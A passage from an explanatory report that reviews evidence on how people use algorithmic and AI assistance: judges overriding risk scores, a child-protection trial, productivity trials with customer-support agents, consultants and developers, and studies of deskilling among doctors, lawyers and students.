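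But Albright also found that the same judges were more likely to reject a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. Criminal Legal News' *Risk assessment tools perpetuate inherent biases and prejudices* quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Even a score with no racial bias could therefore lead to unequal decisions.

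### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies, with explicit instructions that the scores should reduce the prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how sentencing changed, partly by comparing defendants just above and just below a cut-off score, who should otherwise be similar.

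The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found neither a net fall in imprisonment nor a detectable gain in public safety. In an earlier version of their paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In her abstract for a Harvard lecture, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

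Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so their risk scores are higher, but judges systematically gave them shorter sentences than the scores implied. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for their actions. A score that rises heavily with youth can't improve sentencing much if judges think youth is a reason for a shorter sentence.

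### Most overrides made bail decisions worse

Statewide results can hide large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines individual bail judges who could override an algorithm, and develops methods to estimate how accurate each judge's overrides were despite the missing outcomes.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to dramatic events.

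This could be consistent with the Dane County findings, since the judge there may belong to the successful 10%. The two courts' algorithms may also have differed in quality. In practice, it is hard for a court to find out which judges override well.

*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre (2026), concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A child-protection score that helped

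The clearest success comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and investigated about 30% of them.

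For a randomly chosen half of the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%. The algorithm mostly used the family's past contact with child protection, which the workers could look up themselves, and used no information about the new allegation. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

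Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to measure harm to the children. The table shows six kinds of hospital visit that may indicate abuse or neglect. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Type of visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
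| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, though none of the changes is significant at the 5% level. A combined index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Most other methods of combining them gave similar results, and the weakest result had a p-value of 0.10, so the evidence for a benefit is good but not overwhelming.

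The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, though Grimon and Mills had not planned this analysis in advance either. They estimate that about 20 fewer children suffered extreme harm. At a public cost of at least $62,500 per maltreated child, preventing 20 cases would save $1.25 million. Building and running the tool for two years cost about $280,000, so even a quarter of those savings would cover it. However, some of these children had probably suffered abuse before the trial, so preventing further harm might not save the full amount.

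The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, girls and boys, and different ethnic groups narrowed by 50% to 80%, but these results are less certain because chance could explain them. Earlier drafts reported a highly statistically significant reduction because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills found and corrected.

The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups being compared had as few as 23 children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

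### How the social workers used the score

When workers had the score, they investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. But among children with the same score, they chose different ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when workers had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. The children the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to suffer less harm afterwards.

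The meeting notes may help explain this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to mention whether a problem was old, new or urgent. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefit came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The score improved the quality of decisions but did not make meetings significantly shorter.

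This explanation fits the earlier point that repeating information can help people who haven't absorbed it. Nearly everything in the score was already in the files, but the workers had only minutes to read them. They also knew that the score left out the current allegation, so they knew what they had to judge for themselves. The trial cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that any number on the screen would have reminded them to consider the family's history.

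Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers who saw the score prevented slightly more harm than the automatic rule would have, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to their children any further.

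### When an override serves another aim

The social workers also had reason to depart from the score because it predicted a child's risk, while they needed to know whether an investigation would help. A new investigation may not help a high-risk child if the authorities have just completed one. Among children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

This is the omitted-aims argument, that an override can serve a goal the score doesn't measure. It may also apply to the lenders with the slider. In the invented example below, a missed court date does 10 units of harm, and the judge wants to cause as little harm as possible.

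| | Risk of missing court | Expected harm if released | Harm from detention | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant who lives alone | 30% | 3 | 2 | Detain |
| Single parent of a young child | 40% | 4 | 5 | Release |

A researcher who counted only missed court dates would say that the judge had released the wrong person.

The evidence from Virginia supports the argument because judges there were systematically lenient towards young defendants, in line with a long-standing principle. The child-protection trial also supports it, because workers who did not follow the score mechanically still reduced harm.

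The argument that people are pursuing aims other than accuracy is a weaker defence of the bail judges. Bail law often limits them to facts that bear on the risk of misconduct, which rules out many other aims. If the less accurate 90% of judges had been giving up accuracy for fairness, their decisions should at least have been fairer than those of the other 10%, but the 10% were both more accurate and fairer. Overreacting to a dramatic event is also hard to describe as pursuing another aim.

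Judges sometimes have aims the public would not accept. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. These judges were probably protecting their careers. Kentucky judges who rejected lenient advice more often for Black defendants may also have had an aim the score didn't measure, but the law does not allow judges to base these decisions on race.

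Courts could have judges record a reason each time they override a risk score. Researchers could then check whether judges apply that reason equally to everyone and whether it predicts an outcome the court cares about. This would make it easier to tell overrides that serve acceptable aims from those that reflect error or prejudice.

### What the law expects of the person who decides

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. The ruling protects judges' freedom to disagree with a score but does not ensure that they use good judgment when they do.

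The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in courts and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems and to August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

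Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot do the oversight required of them. Green argues that requiring it anyway can make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency that bought it to the official who used it.

The evidence on bail overrides supports Green's first claim, since most judges did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm. But the claim isn't true everywhere. The Dane County judge avoided many of the unnecessary bail orders that the PSA recommended, and the Colorado teams used a limited score well.

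Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its staff can oversee it, before the public decides whether to approve it. Randomised trials like those in Dane County and Colorado can provide that evidence. Officials would have learned from the Dane County trial that the recommendations were too harsh, while the Colorado results would have given officials there a reason to adopt the score.

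## Time saved on tasks, measured and felt

The Colorado social workers made better choices with a score, but their meetings were about as long as before. The Swedish radiologists saved time because the AI removed 44% of their readings, not because they did each one faster. In office work, the main reason to buy an AI assistant is usually to finish each task sooner. Users' impressions of whether that happens are unreliable, so researchers have to measure it.

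### Customer-support agents with suggested replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support for a business software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses by text chat. A tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies during the chat, and agents could send, edit or ignore them.

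The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. Some members of a team therefore got the tool before others did, and the researchers compared how the two groups' output changed. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but weaker than a randomised trial, because managers chose who went first. Agents who received the tool had already been resolving more issues than those who never did.

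After allowing for such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. It shortened the average 43-minute chat by 3.7 minutes, or 8.5%. That would let an agent fit about 9% more chats into an hour, so much of the remaining gain must have come from handling more chats at once. The share of issues resolved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

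The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in output, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The tool's developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training it, so it may have passed on those agents' methods while offering the top performers little they didn't already know.

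During occasional outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. This suggests that some agents had learned from the tool, particularly because those who had often ignored its suggestions showed no such gain. The figures don't show that agents were faster without the tool, because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats.

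### A randomised trial at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of a similar tool. It is probably the strongest workplace evidence published in 2026, but the trial ran in January and February 2024, so it did not test current models. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave the tool to a random 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. At the start of each chat, the tool drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution.

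Agents with the assistant identified the problem 8.2% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter, a saving of less than six seconds. Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds in a chat of almost eight minutes, so eliminating that stage would have shortened the chat by about 8%. Agents also used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have made chats 4.2% shorter.

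Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges had not changed, so agents couldn't offer customers more than before.

The weakest fifth of agents, judged by their earlier ratings, gained 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while the best fifth lost 0.28. Customers of the best agents also returned slightly more often. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly when they came back.

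The rating changes look too large, though. The estimates imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the weakest agents' ratings by more than two points, which is a lot to expect from help with the opening messages. Some agents with poor ratings in the month before the trial had probably been unlucky and would have improved anyway. Ni and colleagues say random assignment should remove this effect because it lets them compare agents with others of the same rank, but the size of the result is still harder to believe than its direction.

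### Consultants and a misleading case

A well-known experiment, whose results were first released in 2023, used an even older model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic assignments and let a random two-thirds use GPT-4 as it was in April 2023.

About half of the consultants worked on an 18-step task, developing and marketing an idea for a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps than those without it and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

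The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial human guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson in writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
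| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer, and they gave higher marks to AI-assisted work even when its recommendation was wrong. A manager who looked only at speed and polish would have preferred the less accurate work. If a consultant's time costs $1 a minute, using GPT-4 without the lesson saved about $7 a case but added 14 errors per 100 cases, so it lost money if each error cost more than about $50.

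These figures are now dated. A current model might notice the clue in the interviews, though the experiment can't show which tasks would mislead it instead. In the 2026 experiment with farm data, few of the analysts who used Claude Code made serious methodological errors. But the consultants' difficulty may outlast GPT-4's particular weaknesses because, as Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) points out, they had no obvious sign of which kind of task they were facing.

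### Where the assisted minutes go

A person with an AI assistant spends less time producing work but takes on other jobs:

assisted time = asking + waiting + reading + checking + repairing

In this invented example, an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a market summary without AI. The AI's drafts need repair 40% of the time, and each repair takes 40 minutes, so repairs add an average of 16 minutes per summary. In the last column, a better model's drafts need repair 10% of the time.

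| Minutes | Easy to check | Hard to check | Hard to check, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reading | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Checking | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Repairing, on average | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 41 | 61 | 49 |
| Saved | 19 | −1 | 11 |

With the older model, checking the draft cancels out the time saved if it takes more than 29 minutes. The better model's drafts take less time to fix, but a careful analyst still has to compare them with their sources, so checking takes as long as before.

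An analyst who skips the check finishes in 15 minutes but, with the older model, hands over a faulty summary 40% of the time. A study that measured only the analyst's time would record this as the largest saving, even if a colleague then had to spend time finding the mistakes.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared how fast developers felt they worked with their measured speed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). They had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

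Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table compares the developers' expectations with the result.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
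| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%. On a task that would have taken two hours without AI, the developers believed they had saved 24 minutes when they had lost about 23.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

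The setting was hard for an AI to help with. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, some unwritten, which the developers knew and the AI did not. The slowdown was greater on the tasks developers knew best. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also logged their own times in the trial, so they knew how long they had spent on a task with AI, but they misjudged how long the same task would have taken without it.

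### Why the 2025 figure is out of date

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can carry out a whole programming task. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

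Even these figures are unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

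Withholding such tasks can hide most of the saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts eight to nine hours each and two to one hour each. All ten then take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving will be 10%.

Agents also make time harder to measure. If a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs, each task might take an hour by the clock, even though the developer spent only 70 minutes in total. Some participants told METR they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

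METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis on an online forum, estimates a saving of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour large effects. The overall estimate without those assumptions was about 6%.

Selection may have affected the first trial too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks they considered too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools on tasks they were willing to submit, and is not an estimate of how AI affects developers now.

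### Why reported savings are weak evidence

To report how much time AI saved them, people have to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. They may also think a task went faster because it felt easier. Some developers in METR's study said that working with AI took less effort, and an hour spent reading drafts may feel shorter than an hour spent writing.

Doing a task faster doesn't always save time. If someone uses AI to make a chart in 10 minutes that would have taken two hours by hand, they save 110 minutes only if they would have made the chart anyway. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and the value of the work separately in a May survey, but warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

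These problems make surveys hard to interpret. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and estimated that generative AI reduces working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But output changed by about the same amount for workers who saved more time as for those who saved less. Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly took the saved time as leisure at work. Some of the savings may instead not have been real, as with METR's developers.

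### Who saves the most time

Novices gain time partly because they take longer without AI. In the earlier example, a summary that is easy to check takes 41 minutes with AI. A beginner who would need 90 minutes alone saves more than half that time, while an expert who would need 40 saves nothing. But this assumes that the beginner can check the draft as quickly and as well as the expert.

Other experiments also found larger gains for people who started behind. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with it, and less educated people gained the most.

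Among the consultants using GPT-4, those who scored in the bottom half on an initial task improved by 31%, and those in the top half improved by 11%. Part of that difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

AI can also create new differences between people. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with a language model or with ordinary materials. The model helped on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Gains depended on how well people could question the model, filter its answers and check them. Those who did this badly gained little or did worse. The support agents needed less of this skill because their tool followed the chat and suggested replies without being prompted.

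The time saved depends on the type of task, even for the same worker. The support tool shortened chats about the most common problems by about 10% and chats about moderately rare ones by 14%. Agents already knew how to handle the common problems, while the tool's training data included enough examples of the rarer ones for it to help.

An average saving can therefore be a poor reason to give everyone the same tool. If half of a company's staff become 20% faster and the other half 10% slower, the average shows a modest gain, but the company would do better to give the tool only to the first half. Ni and colleagues advise companies to consider agents' skill when introducing an assistant, but Alibaba gave its assistant to every agent the day after the trial ended.

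## What happens to people's skill

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with assistance. Most trials of assistants measure people only while they have the tool. The software company's support agents were an exception, because the tool had occasional outages, and their chats stayed shorter during them. An employer that keeps its staff for years needs to know how well they work with and without the tool, and how many of the tool's errors they can catch.

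People's performance with an AI can improve while their skill without it declines. For example, a radiologist's reports could become more accurate every year with an AI, even as the radiologist gets worse at reading scans alone. People can also miss an AI's errors, either because they don't check its output (reduced monitoring) or because they check carefully but no longer know enough to see what is wrong. Paying people to check won't help in the second case.

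Scientific American cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that over-reliance on AI would erode their skills.

### What a single session leaves out

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that describe how people change as they use a tool. The invented figures below give doctors' accuracy after a year, by whether they had advice during the year and whether they have it today.

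| | Accuracy today with advice | Accuracy today without advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice during the year | 80% | 70% |
| Advice on every case during the year | 77% | 66% |

The immediate effect is what advice does for someone who has never had it before, here a gain of 10 points (80 − 70). The habituation effect is the change that comes from being used to advice, a loss of 3 points (77 − 80). Together they make up the global effect, the difference between always and never having advice:

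global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 3 = 7 points

The skilling effect is the score of people who have just lost the tool minus the score of people who never had it. Here it is −4 points (66 − 70), which is deskilling. A positive figure would mean people had learned from the tool.

A one-session experiment uses only the top row of the table, so it would show a 10-point gain but not the other effects. None of the four directly measures how many of the tool's errors people catch. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice and compare experienced users with new ones.

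Longer trials can also mislead if each person gets advice on some cases but not others. If occasional use changed the doctors as much as constant use, such a trial would compare 77% with 66% and report a gain of 11 points, when the true gain over never having the tool is 7. The other 4 points would come from the doctors getting worse at working without the tool. The Swedish mammography trial has this weakness in principle, since the same radiologists read mammograms from both groups, though there is no evidence that their unaided reading declined.

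Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that assigns some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, some to start at different times and some to stop at different times. People who have just stopped show how using the tool has changed their own skill (the skilling effect). Each comparison uses only some of the participants, so the trial needs more of them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

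### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can draw a box around suspicious tissue on the video. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

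*Augmentation or erosion?* compares only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the patients could have changed too. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible causes. In colonoscopy, detection depends heavily on the mix of patients. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found sizeable polyps in 56% of patients they were monitoring because of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If 10 in every 100 patients came from the second group instead of the first, detection would fall by about 4 percentage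 points without any change in skill.

After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of examinations in the three months after it arrived, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone before it arrived, which suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Data from similar clinics that did not adopt AI would have shown whether detection fell there too in those months.

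In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
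|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors performed about as well after losing the AI as they had before getting it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors also showed no significant loss (0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

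The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. They cite eye-tracking research in which people's eyes moved over less of the screen when they had a detection system, a habit people might pick up and lose quickly. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

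The Norwegian trial has no comparison group either. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came about 17 months after the first, on average. Ordinary practice might have improved their skill over that time and hidden any loss caused by the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge their skill individually.

### Patent lawyers after three months

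A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A randomly chosen group received an AI tool for drafting patents and training in it, and used the tool in their daily work. The others worked as usual.

Independent attorneys scored test drafts without knowing which lawyers had access to AI. Market Business News reports that drafts written with AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. A gain of 0.34 would move a median draft to about the 63rd percentile. The time saved is less certain. According to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, lawyers with AI reported saving about 10 minutes on a task that otherwise took 112, but by day 90 the saving was no longer statistically clear.

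After 90 days, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected patent drafts without AI. This tests unaided skill and comes close to testing whether a lawyer could catch an AI's errors, since lawyers with AI tools have to review drafts every day. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than similar lawyers who had not, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the trial. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko write that the juniors had more strong results and more weak ones.

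The juniors who used AI did about as well as juniors who had spent the same three months working without it, so their result is not deskilling. On average, the tool had no detectable effect on their learning. But the juniors' drafts had improved more than the seniors' when both had AI, and a partner who judged the juniors by those drafts would have overestimated how much they had learned. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warns young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence".

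The trial provides very little evidence on juniors, because only 24 took the unaided test and only 7 of those had worked without AI. A rough calculation that treats each junior as a single score gives a margin of error of about ±0.9 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have missed a gain for juniors as large as the one for seniors, or an equally large loss. It is also hard to tell whether the spread of scores differed between the groups when one had only seven people.

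Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything. If senior lawyers who struggled with the AI were especially likely to drop out, the results would overstate its benefit. The trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a plan for up to 350 participants and a comparison of junior and expert lawyers, but does not mention the seven-year dividing line.

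Google funded the trial and supplied the tool, and the participating firms draft patents for Google. Six of the seven researchers work at Google, and Autor, an economist at MIT, is a visiting fellow there. According to the trial's registration, the group with AI was to be twice the size of the other, partly to help Google gain users. The scorers did not know who had used AI, which limits how far these interests could affect the results, and the finding about juniors does little to help sell the product. Still, the paper has not been peer reviewed, and nobody has yet repeated the trial with independent funding.

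### Asking for answers or explanations

The split among junior lawyers might reflect how they used the tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for Anthropic. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with an unfamiliar Python library and let half of them use an AI assistant. All the engineers then took a quiz about the library without using AI.

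*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing faulty code, the skill an engineer most needs when checking an AI's work. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

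Screen recordings showed large differences between users. Engineers who had the AI write the code or fix their errors typically scored below 40%. Those who asked about concepts, or asked the AI to explain the code it produced, scored 65% or more, about the same as the engineers without AI. The groups were very small, and because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

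An earlier experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose how the assistant behaved. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that gave hints instead of answers. A third group practised without a chatbot. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had used the hints version did about as well as the third group.

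AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use AI while studying scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. Part of the gain remained a week later. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and with rule-breakers excluded the gain was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them. The participants were there to learn, while Shen and Tamkin had encouraged their engineers to finish quickly. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that, among these students, those who had the AI explain concepts gained most, and those who had it write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

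Good work done with AI can also improve later work without any change in skill. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes a trial in which about 100 law students summarised legal sources, half of the students using AI, and then all applied the law to a client's problem without it. Those who had used AI did better on the client's problem, which the researchers attribute to having better material to build on. That is useful to a law firm, but it doesn't show that the students would reason better about a new problem from scratch.

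When all the students later revised their own memos with AI, weak memos improved, but many strong ones got worse. Some students who could reason well alone evidently failed to notice when the AI's changes weakened their argument.

### Why Go players got better

Professional players of the board game Go are the clearest case of experts whose unaided skill improved after a superhuman AI appeared. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs later became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

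Researchers used a Go program to score professionals' moves, comparing the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also departed more often from earlier players' sequences, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before AlphaGo. This suggests that they did more than memorise the program's openings.

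This is another before-and-after comparison, and a program that scores moves will give higher scores to players who imitate programs. But the result is more convincing than a change between two three-month periods, because the earlier trend covers more than 60 years. The scores are also a reasonable measure of how good a move is, since the program beats every human player.

Go players had much better conditions for learning than doctors in a clinic. Tournament rules forbid them to consult a program during a game, so they can benefit from it only by learning. Afterwards, they can use the program to review the game move by move, see where their chances of winning fell and try alternatives. A doctor doing a colonoscopy sees the AI's box around a suspected polyp while still searching, and so has less reason to find the polyp alone. If both the doctor and the AI miss a polyp, the doctor may never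 find out. Go players are also paid to win without help, whereas staff have little reason to practise without a tool that their employer expects to be available every day.

Some of these conditions could exist at work. A radiologist could read a set of old scans alone, then compare each reading with the AI's and with the biopsy result. An engineer could solve a problem first and then ask the AI to criticise the solution.

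### What a small yearly loss costs

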